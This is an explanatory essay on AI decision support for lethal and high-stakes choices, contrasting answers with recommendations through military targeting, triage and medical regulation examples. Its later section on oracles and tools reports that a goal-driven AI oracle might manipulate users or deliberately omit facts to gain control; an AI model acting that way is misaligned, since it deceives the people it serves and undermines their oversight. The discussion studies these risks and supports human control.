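# Human control of AI decisions in high-stakes and lethal settings: should AI answer questions or recommend actions?

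## How AI advises people who make life-and-death decisions

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises the person who formally makes a decision. Military officers use such systems to find and choose targets, and pilots use them to avoid other aircraft. Researchers are developing them for medics who must decide which casualty to treat first. The two main kinds of output are answers and recommendations. An answer reports facts, probabilities or evidence in reply to a person's question and leaves open what to do. A recommendation names the action to take or ranks the possible actions. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which a machine should supply when a wrong choice can kill someone.

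The disagreement has sharpened as the pace of such decisions has risen. AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in early 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this average how long anyone looked at a given target, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. At a hearing that September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over such decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

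### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) adopt a broad definition of a decision support system as a set of procedures, based on some model, that processes data and judgements to help people at any level of command with problems that have no fixed method of solution. Such a system doesn't have to use AI. Armed forces have used rule-based tools for decades, such as programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always give the same result for the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how they got from input to output. Commanders want these systems because commanders have to combine a lot of information quickly, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Nadibaidze and her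 co-authors are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, and they find many cases in which the software appears to weaken that role.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) mentions the Israeli Harpy drone as an arguable early case. From the early 1990s, it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. The Pentagon separates such weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Both categories describe weapons, so software that proposes a course of action, the military term for one of the plans a commander can choose between, does not clearly fit either. In 2026 a White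 House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive that contains these definitions, and Just Security urged it to address the gap.

Decision-support software for targeting, such as the US military's Maven, can detect objects and people in surveillance data, nominate some of them as targets and rank them by priority. An officer then approves or rejects the target, and someone else may fire the weapon.

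The example from emergency medicine, a programme called In the Moment run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is still a research project. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as help for people who must perform triage, or sort casualties by urgency, in an emergency. But in its call for proposals, which the paper reprints, DARPA asked for algorithms that could take over decisions with no human in the process, in fields such as combat triage.

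Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first informs pilots and then recommends an action. Its first alert draws the crew's attention to another aircraft nearby. If the two aircraft keep getting closer, a second alert seconds later instructs the pilot to climb or descend. In most aircraft, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand.

### Four stages of automation

Engineers had a way of describing these differences long before the present systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four classes:

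1. Information acquisition: gathering the data, for instance by photographing a site or retrieving a record.
2. Information analysis: working out what the data mean, for instance by comparing two photographs or estimating a probability.
3. Decision and action selection: choosing what to do.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

Designers can automate each of the four stages to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. One targeting system might collect and analyse images with no human help, draft a list of targets for an officer to edit, and leave it entirely to a pilot to release the weapon. It therefore makes little sense to ask how automated the system is as a whole. An autonomous weapon runs all four stages by itself once a person has switched it on.

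An AI system answers questions in the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, and recommends actions in the third. Retrieving the date of a photograph is gathering information, and estimating the chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher is analysing it. The stages give only a preliminary classification, because the exact test for a recommendation must also cover outputs that suggest an action without naming it.

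Wording matters even well within the second stage. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting one forecast, neither of which recommends an action. A screen could show that there is a 90% chance of an uprising, or that in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators, observers recorded unrest within a certain number of weeks. They call the first a prediction and the second situational awareness, and they prefer the second because it shows what the number is based on. A reader can then ask how many past cases there were and whether this country resembles them.

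Parasuraman and his co-authors divide the third stage more finely, using a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person works unaided. At level 2 the computer lists all the available actions, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards, down to nothing at level 10. Recommendations start at about level 3, since a computer that has ruled out most of the options has already made part of the choice. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the computer acts, rather than waits, when the person does nothing.

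Some products handle only one stage. Probasco and colleagues mention a tool that uses an image to identify which areas an observer such as a sniper can and cannot see. Its task is narrow, so its makers can test it properly. They also describe early demonstrations of military assistants that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A user could ask such an assistant to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle, which covers all four stages in one conversation. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will use such a system for tasks nobody has tested, and that its conversational style encourages them to treat it as a companion. A chat window also makes it hard to limit AI to answering, because the user's next message can turn an answering system into a recommending one.

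### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role with a different vocabulary, that of "the loop", meaning a cycle of decision and action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out the common definitions for robotic weapons:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it.
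- With the human out of the loop, the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

A weapon with a human in the loop is roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and one with a human on the loop is close to what it calls operator-supervised. Whether the human is in or on the loop depends partly on policy. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can execute a whole mission under supervision. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator in the field still makes the final decision on each engagement, and so is in the loop.

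DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should give up this vocabulary, starting from the difficulty of deciding where a loop begins and ends. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver using it is in the loop if the loop covers all of the driving, but the same driver is on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance.

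His second complaint, that the term sets no minimum for what the person must be able to do, matters more for decision support. The term covers both someone who understands the inputs and can change the result and someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a red light comes on. DiNapoli's example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, usually in a very short window before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. One former operator described this as close to the limit of what people can react to, and some critics conclude that the operator is really out of the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter.

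DiNapoli also draws on the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who identified nine roles for a human in the loop. These include correcting the machine's errors, slowing the process down, bearing liability, and preserving a human job. A rule that requires a human in the loop does not specify which role the person should fill.

The term "human in the loop" distinguishes a drone that waits for a command from a Harpy, a large difference in the law of weapons. It cannot distinguish careful decision support from careless decision support, because a person makes the formal decision by definition and so every such system has a human in the loop. DiNapoli would replace the term, which describes only the person's position, with "meaningful human control", a standard that concerns what the person knows and can do in that position.

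Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Probasco and colleagues describe untrained users who assume that the system knows best even when their own judgement differs, especially in tasks with large amounts of data, where people regard computers as superior.

Inattention is a separate problem, and aviation has dealt with it for longer. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, warns that people may watch a machine less closely the more consistently it works. In laboratory studies, people who had other tasks to do at the same time got worse at monitoring in as little as 20 minutes, and the standard advises against having people do nothing but monitor for longer than that. It recommends giving users an active part in control, which may make failures easier for them to detect.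 An officer who approves one correct target after another for a whole shift is in much the same position, though the standard's evidence does not come from targeting.

### A building beside a naval base

In a hypothetical case, an officer has to decide whether to put a building beside an enemy naval base on tonight's list of air strikes. A military file from seven years ago describes the building as a barracks. Since then, someone has built a wall between the building and the base and opened a gate onto the street. A decision-support system could present the building in five ways.

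| Form of output | What the officer sees | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw imagery | Old and new satellite photographs, without labels | Gathering information |
| A reply | She asks "when was this last checked?" and reads "seven years ago" | Gathering information |
| Evidence for and against military use | For: the file lists a barracks, and the base is next door. Against: there is a new wall and a separate gate, and the file is old | Analysing information |
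| A ranked target list | The building is 14th of 60 | Selecting a decision |
| An instruction | "Strike", with a button to approve | Selecting a decision |

The photographs contain everything she needs, but she has to notice the wall herself, and she has 59 other sites to look at. The reply about the date is short and hard to misread, but it helps only if she thinks to ask. The third form tells her about the wall without her asking, but it takes longer to read, and someone has had to decide what counts as evidence. The ranked list and the instruction could be based on the same data, but with either one she might approve the strike without learning that the wall exists. They also take the least time, which matters if the enemy is about to launch missiles from the base.

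She makes the decision in all five versions, so each has a human in the loop. People asked similar questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting after a deadly strike on a school in Iran in early 2026.

Which of the five forms should she get, and does that depend on whether she has an hour or ten seconds? What must she know and be able to do before her approval amounts to control? Both answers depend in part on how well people decide when a machine gives them information and how well they decide when it tells them what to do, which researchers can measure.

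## What separates an answer from a recommendation

The officer deciding about the building beside the naval base has to judge how likely the building is to be military and how bad it would be to be wrong. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, treats these as separate inputs. An AI needs to estimate only the likelihood to answer whether the building is military, but to recommend an action it must also judge how bad a mistake would be.

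An answer gives P(state | evidence), the probability of a state of the world given the evidence. Here the state is "the building is military", and the evidence is the old file and the photographs. When the answer is a plain fact, such as the date of the file, that probability is 1 or close to it.

A recommendation also needs a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The standard rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

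EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

For each act, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability given that act, then adds the results. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so she should take it. Another walker values the same outcomes at 8, 4 and 2. He ranks them in the same order but minds getting wet less. For him, leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so he should leave it. The forecast is equally useful to both walkers, but the advice to take an umbrella is good only for the first.

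In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) call estimating the state of the world "prediction" and working out what each outcome is worth "judgment". In their radiology example, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide on a biopsy, someone still has to know what doing the biopsy and doing nothing are each worth in all three cases. The economists assumed that only people could supply these values, because they saw no way for an AI to work out human preferences. That assumption is dated, since a current chatbot will propose a full set of values if asked, though they may not be the patient's.

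### The value of L

Suppose the system puts the chance that the building is military at 90%, and that otherwise it is a school. Let a strike on a military building be worth 1, let a strike on a school cost L, and let holding fire be worth 0. The expected utility of striking is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

which is above 0 only if L is below 9. If an officer thinks that hitting the school would be 5 times as bad as a correct strike would be good, striking scores 0.4 and she should strike. If she thinks it would be 20 times as bad, striking scores −1.1 and she should hold fire. The same answer supports opposite recommendations.

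If the screen shows "strike" and the 90%, the officer can work out that the system used an L below 9, but not whether it was 8 or 0.5. If it shows only "strike", she can't work out even that limit. Some software, such as a language model that simply writes "strike", may never have calculated an L, but its advice still suits only someone whose L is below 9.

Medical statisticians do the same arithmetic in reverse in a method called decision curve analysis. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not if it was lower. The ratio of the harms equals the odds against cancer at his threshold, which are 80 to 20, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an officer with an L of 5 would strike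 at anything above about 83%, and one with an L of 20 would wait for about 95%. A headquarters with a threshold of 90% has an L of 9, even if nobody there has discussed that ratio.

The 0 for holding fire is a value judgement too. If the building houses a missile crew that will fire tonight, leaving it alone allows harm, and if that harm is scored as 1, striking is better for any L below 18. The list of options also matters. Suppose holding fire is again worth 0, but the officer could send a drone to find out for certain what the building is, then strike only if it is military. That plan is worth 0.9 minus the harm from the delay. For an officer with an L of 5, it is better than an immediate strike unless that harm exceeds 0.5. Software that compares only "strike" and "hold fire" would still recommend that she strike.

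*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion encyclopedia entry on rival theories, lists four challenges to expected utility theory, including goods that people cannot measure on one scale and probabilities that nobody can state precisely. Both arise in targeting. An officer may refuse to say how many barracks a school is worth. And the 90% may mean "somewhere between 80% and 95%", which puts the break-even L anywhere from 4 to 19 and leaves an officer with an L of 5 without a clear verdict. These objections make a recommendation harder to justify, but they don't change its definition. Anyone who names an action as the one to take has ranked it above the others by some method, and the evidence alone doesn't supply that ranking.

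### Values inside an answer

Answers can involve value judgments too. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Software that labels the building "military" raises the same problem, because someone chose how high the probability must be for that label, and a sensible choice depends on what happens when the label is wrong. Showing the probability instead of the label removes most of this difficulty, though someone still had to decide that the estimate was good enough to show.

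The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a different line, between descriptive output and output that is prescriptive or predictive, in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. In its descriptive example, software classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In its other example, the software gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery as the best course of action. The ICRC advises particular caution about tools that recommend courses of action or make predictions.

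Under the definition from decision theory, the 85% is part of the answer, and only the sentence about artillery is a recommendation. The 85% is also more useful than the classification alone, from which the officer can't tell whether the software's confidence was 99% or 60%. The ICRC groups predictions with recommendations because the more a system infers from its data, the more assumptions it builds in, and the harder they are for users to check. That is a good reason to distrust a complicated output, but it applies to answers as much as to recommendations.

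### Four tests

One way to find out whether an output contains a view about what to do is to change L and keep the evidence fixed. The 90% stays the same whether L is 5 or 20, while "strike" turns into "hold fire". Users can rarely run that check on a working system, but they can ask four questions:

1. Who raised the question? An officer who asks when someone last checked the file has chosen what to think about. A system that brings up a building unprompted has directed her attention to it.
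2. Who set the goal? Someone decided what counts as a good result, such as the fewest missile launches tonight or the fewest civilian deaths.
3. Who compared the options? If the output puts one action above another, it is a recommendation, even if it is phrased as a statement of fact.
4. What happens if the person does nothing? An answer leaves things as they were, but some systems go ahead unless the person stops them.

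Whether an output is a recommendation depends only on whether it compares options. The other questions show how much of the decision the officer has handed to the AI, which can be a great deal even if the output never uses the word "strike". The table applies the tests to six hard cases.

| Output | Who raised the question? | Who set the goal? | Who compared the options? | If she does nothing | Result |
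| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score: "90% military" | Whoever ordered the scoring | The officer, unless a cut-off applies | The officer | No strike | Answer |
| List ranked by priority for attack | The system | The designers | The system | No strike | Recommendation |
| Alert: "possible launcher, look now" | The system | Whoever set the threshold | The system, on whether to look | No strike | Recommendation to look |
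| Default: the target stays on the list unless she removes it | The system | The designers | The designers | The strike goes ahead | Recommendation that takes effect by itself |
| Selective summary that omits the new wall | The officer | Whoever chose the facts | The officer, on partial evidence | No strike | Misleading answer |
| Reply to "what would a prudent commander do?" | The officer | The system | The system | No strike | Recommendation |

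Whether a ranked list is an answer or a recommendation depends on what the software ranks by. Suppose a correct strike is worth 1. A harbour site is 90% likely to be military, and striking it by mistake would do 20 units of harm. A desert site is 70% likely to be military, and a mistake there would do only 1. Sorting by probability puts the harbour first and gives an answer, while sorting by expected utility puts the desert first, by 0.4 to −1.1, and gives a recommendation. Either list could be headed "priority targets", so the heading doesn't show which kind it is.

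An alert depends on a threshold, and choosing that threshold involves a value judgement, much as recommending "strike" does. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of software that screens patients for opioid misuse, tests thresholds from 5% to 50%. At 5%, catching one real case is worth 19 unnecessary interventions, while at 50% it is worth one. A doctor who sees the alert can't tell which trade-off it reflects unless the designers disclose the threshold.

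A default, which needs no words, belongs at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts unless a person vetoes the action. An officer who is asleep or busy with the other 59 sites has therefore in effect agreed.

A selective summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the building is 90% likely to be military given the file and the naval base next door, but only 60% likely once the new wall and the street gate are included. The break-even L then falls from 9 to 1.5. An officer whose summary omits the wall will arrive at 90%, which fits the evidence she has seen but not everything the system has. Every summary leaves something out, so a reasonable standard is that it should include any fact that could change what a careful officer would do.

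The system has to pick a value for L before it can reply to "What would a prudent commander do?", even though the question sounds factual, because how prudent a commander is depends on how much weight she gives to a mistake. If the officer asks what commanders did in the last 20 similar cases, the system can answer from the record. It can also answer if she asks which option scores higher when L is 20, because she has supplied the value and the system only does the arithmetic.

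### A credit score that counts as a decision

The risk score is an answer by all four tests, but the EU's highest court has ruled that a score can be a decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023, C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, the company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

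Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

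The Court had a practical reason for refusing to treat the score as mere preparation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant the detailed explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, even though its score had settled the matter. The bank might owe her one, but it generally wouldn't have the information to provide it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The Court's reasoning on Article 22 is based on how strongly lenders draw on the score, and it contains no finding about how employees reviewed individual cases. Some accounts read more into the ruling. For example, *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection authority, reports that bank employees never contested the scores and that the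 Court therefore found their involvement not meaningful.

The Court's test therefore depends on how people use an output, while the four tests mostly concern the output itself. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically and only information at a bank that treats it as a minor factor. The judgment doesn't govern military targeting, but a similar problem would arise in a headquarters that struck every building scored above 85%. An answer of "90% military" would then have the effect of an order. Whoever chose the 85% threshold would have fixed L at about 5.7 for every building on the list, including those next to schools.

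### Options and directives in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks first at the form of the output and the time available to check it. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. Two of these are that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The law uses "recommendation" broadly, but under the FDA's non-binding guidance, software meets the recommendation condition if it offers options and fails it if it issues directives. Software that issues directives is still allowed, but the FDA oversees it as a medical device.

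In the 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a prioritised list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat met the condition on recommendations, but a single specific treatment did not. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, because it thought a doctor was more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. A risk score for a particular disease also failed, because the FDA counted it as a specific output. Decision theory would suggest the opposite result, because a prioritised list ranks actions and a probability doesn't. The FDA's rule makes more sense as an attempt to keep doctors thinking, because a list gives them options to compare.

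The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) relaxed this rule in January. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. For example, software may suggest a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The policy also covers a risk score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA will still oversee one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software may direct patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway without FDA oversight, but not patients with acute back pain after an injury.

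Time pressure used to count against software under both the condition on recommendations and the condition on independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained on behalf of the FDA that it now counts only under the second. The FDA still regulates an urgent tool, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device. But the reasoning has improved, because a doctor in a hurry loses the chance to check the software's output, whether it is a recommendation or a probability, and the hurry doesn't change which of the two it is.

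The weak point in the new policy is the phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate". To establish that, someone has to compare the options and rule out all but one, and that step separates a recommendation from an answer. The developer will presumably do this before any doctor has seen the patient.

### How sharp the distinction is

The distinction is sharp in principle, because a probability doesn't depend on L and a choice of action under uncertainty does. How much it matters in practice depends on the evidence. If the building is 50% likely to be military, striking is the better choice only when L is below 1. At 99.9%, it is the better choice for any L below 999. As the evidence approaches certainty, people with different values increasingly agree on what to do, and the answer alone is almost enough to decide the action. Agrawal and colleagues show this with credit card fraud. A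 bank that knows a payment is genuine can simply approve it, but a bank that is unsure also needs to know how much worse it is to let a fraud through than to turn away an honest customer.

A doctor whose patient has only one sensible treatment is in much the same position as that bank, and this similarity is the best argument for the FDA's relaxed rule. Decisions to kill are harder to settle with evidence alone, because L can be very large and people disagree widely about it. An officer who thinks of a full classroom might put L at 200, and for her even 99% would not justify the strike.

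## The case for AI that only answers, and the objections to it

An officer who puts L at 5 and one who puts it at 200 can use the same answer, but no single recommendation suits them both. The case for limiting AI to answers when lives are at stake starts from this difference. The full argument has five premises:

1. Choosing between lives and aims is a value judgement.
2. That judgement belongs to a person who bears responsibility for it.
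3. A recommendation tends to displace the person's judgement.
4. An answer leaves it in place.
5. Answers are easier to check than plans.

If all five premises are true, a system should give the officer information about the building beside the naval base and let her decide whether to strike. The argument combines moral claims about who should choose with factual claims about how people react to advice, so critics can challenge it in several ways. They can also accept every premise and still object that people will die because nobody asked the system the right question.

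### The values inside a better plan

Military headquarters decide which units to send where and which buildings to hit. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Simpson argues that AI will soon draft such courses of action and that commanders may have a duty to follow them. A commander's core goal is to achieve the objective with as little risk as possible to her personnel and to civilians. If a machine's plan would do this better, and her armed forces know that it would, Simpson thinks she should follow it. Whether she should defer to the machine then depends largely on which of them is more competent, and it may be the machine.

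Simpson's main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the commentators, and AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson expects planning software to produce similar surprises, such as sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. The software may have calculated that the streets hold hardly any enemy foot soldiers and that the tank can drive the enemy from positions guarding a bridge. A commander who accepts only plans that make sense to her would miss that chance.

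The difficulty is in the word "better", since a plan can do well by one measure and badly by another. Suppose the software compares three plans for taking the bridge:

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected deaths among her soldiers | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 10 | 5 |
| B | 80% | 6 | 12 |
| C | 80% | 6 | 4 |

To choose between A and B, the commander has to decide whether four soldiers' lives and a 10-point gain in the chance of success are worth seven more civilian deaths. More accurate software wouldn't settle that. Plan C does at least as well as the others by every measure, so almost any commander should prefer it, and Simpson's duty to comply is convincing in this case. But the commander can know this about C only if the software answers her questions by showing her all three figures.

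Simpson himself gives two reasons to doubt that plans are free of values. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. He notes that this design decision hardly matters in Go but a similar one in real life could matter a great deal. He also points out that an unusual plan almost always makes some soldiers safer by putting others in more danger, and those soldiers may never find out.

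### Who is responsible

Even if the choice involves values, the commander may not be the person responsible for it. Simpson thinks planning software will move responsibility from commanders to the institutions that authorise the software. A commander can't judge a surprising plan by the usual tactical principles, because the plan goes against them. She can judge it only by the system's general record, and vouching for that record is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved the system. If she uses the system as they directed and the plan fails, Simpson thinks she is not to blame. He extends this to plans that look ordinary, and adds that she would deserve no praise for a victory either.

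Requiring an operator's approval doesn't necessarily make her responsible again. Simpson imagines a naval gun that has to hit 1,000 targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise it. The operator is in the loop, but she has no time to judge a single target. He thinks it would be exploitative to put her in this position so that the military can blame her for mistakes.

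Someone who thinks AI should only answer questions can agree that this is how things work and still see it as a danger. The people who approve a system judge its average performance, and they do not know about the new wall beside the naval base. Unless someone in the headquarters is responsible for judging that building, quite possibly nobody will.

Simpson cares more about how many people die wrongly than about who decided. In earlier work with a co-author, he argued that autonomous weapons could be permissible if they put non-combatants at less risk than armed forces without such weapons would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. This standard is hard to dismiss, because a family living in a targeted building would presumably care more about the chance of a bomb than about who had assessed that chance.

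The premise about responsibility is therefore weakest where everyone knows that the machine is more accurate. This is hard to know in war. Simpson concedes that training can't fully show how well a system predicts an enemy's actions, because the real enemy isn't part of it and adapts once the fighting starts. The duty to comply that he proposes depends on evidence that commanders will often lack.

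If nobody can explain why an AI recommends a treatment, a patient may refuse it and accept worse odds. Simpson argues that a commander can't do the same, because the extra risk would fall on subordinates who have to obey her.

### Whether recommendations displace judgement

One objection to limiting AI to answers is that commanders have always received recommendations. Staff officers draft courses of action and argue for them, and nobody concludes that the general has stopped thinking. On this view, it is unclear why a recommendation from software should be different.

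One difference is that a general can ask a major on her staff why he wants to send a tank into the town, and she may know from experience that he relies on tanks too much. But in Simpson's example, the assessments behind the software's plan may be hidden from her. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust an advisory system, the less they check its output before acting on it.

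Branwen describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to several programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Chess players lost little by handing over their judgement because everyone agreed on what counted as winning, but officers don't agree on L. An officer who approves whatever the program suggests has adopted its L, probably without knowing what it is. Experiments can measure how often people give up their judgement in this way.

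### Whether answers leave judgement in place

Answers can steer people too. The summary that left out the new wall pushed the officer towards a strike without recommending one. A defender of AI that only answers can reply that this was a bad answer, and that someone could have caught the omission by comparing the summary with the file. But a recommendation can contain someone else's L even if it omits nothing.

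Dependence is harder to prevent. Armstrong (2013), writing about far more capable AI that only answers questions, warned that people could become dependent on it. An answer leaves room for human judgement but doesn't ensure that anyone exercises it. For example, an officer who lets a cut-off score decide has stopped judging, even though no system recommended a strike.

A determined user can also rebuild a recommendation from answers. For each of the 60 sites, the officer could ask for the chance that it is military, how many people a mistaken strike would kill and what would happen if she did nothing. Then she could ask the system to score the sites with an L of 20 and sort them. This is less of a problem when she chooses L herself than when other software sends the questions for her, using an L that a programmer typed in months ago. In that case the AI model gives only answers, but the officer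 still receives a ranked list of targets. A rule that allows only answers would therefore have to cover everything between the model and the officer's screen.

### Checking answers and checking plans

A plan is hard to check partly because it depends on many answers. If it relies on ten independent predictions, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Someone checking the plan would have to examine every prediction and work out what values went into it.

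Investigators can also compare answers with what turned out to be true. If a system gave each of 1,000 buildings a 90% chance of being military and only 700 were, it was overconfident. Investigators can't test a recommendation to strike so directly, because nobody can see what would have happened if the officer had held fire.

But some answers are just as hard to test. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) contrasts the use of AI in decisions to go to war with cryptography. People who use codes know they want to send messages securely, and they can discover a failure when the enemy acts on a message it has read. Leaders who have started a war on an AI's advice can never learn what would have happened otherwise. One of the paper's examples is a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's interpretation of enemy troop movements. That interpretation is an answer, but leaders who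 strike first lose the chance to find out whether the enemy was going to attack.

But some plans are easy to check. Finding a route for a convoy may take hours, while an officer with good maps can confirm in minutes that every bridge on the route will bear the weight. So the premise is true mainly of answers about things that someone can inspect directly, such as the date on a file or the position of a wall.

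### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

Researchers who worry about AI more capable than people have spent over a decade debating a similar restriction. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether a superintelligent system with flawed goals could be contained by making it an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is that most oracles would have an incentive to gain control by manipulating users through their answers. An oracle with goals could therefore leave out facts deliberately, whereas the software that left out the wall had no such purpose.

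Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the debate was neglecting ordinary software. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for seeming to assume that such AI would be an agent. He described two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both use data to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone.

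Karnofsky's tool ranks actions, so it makes recommendations under the definition from decision theory. But it has an advantage over software that shows only "strike", because the user can see and change P. A targeting tool built this way would let the officer enter her own L.

Branwen expects people to replace such tools with agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed, so a competitor gains by removing the person. Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so in principle it should never do worse than one. Branwen also sees the line between advising and acting as blurred, because so many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice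 changes the traffic.

The industry has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says the leading companies are now focusing on agents that plan and act across almost every kind of task. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, in which one part generates theories that explain the available data and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory between questions. It is trained to give the single correct probability for each question, which should leave it no freedom to choose answers for their effects.

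Scientist AI is supposed to have no preference about how the world turns out. Bengio and his co-authors distinguish software that has preferences from software that doesn't much as decision theory does. They argue that software trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but that software that artificially gives one category twice the weight of another does. An L of 2 is roughly this kind of weight.

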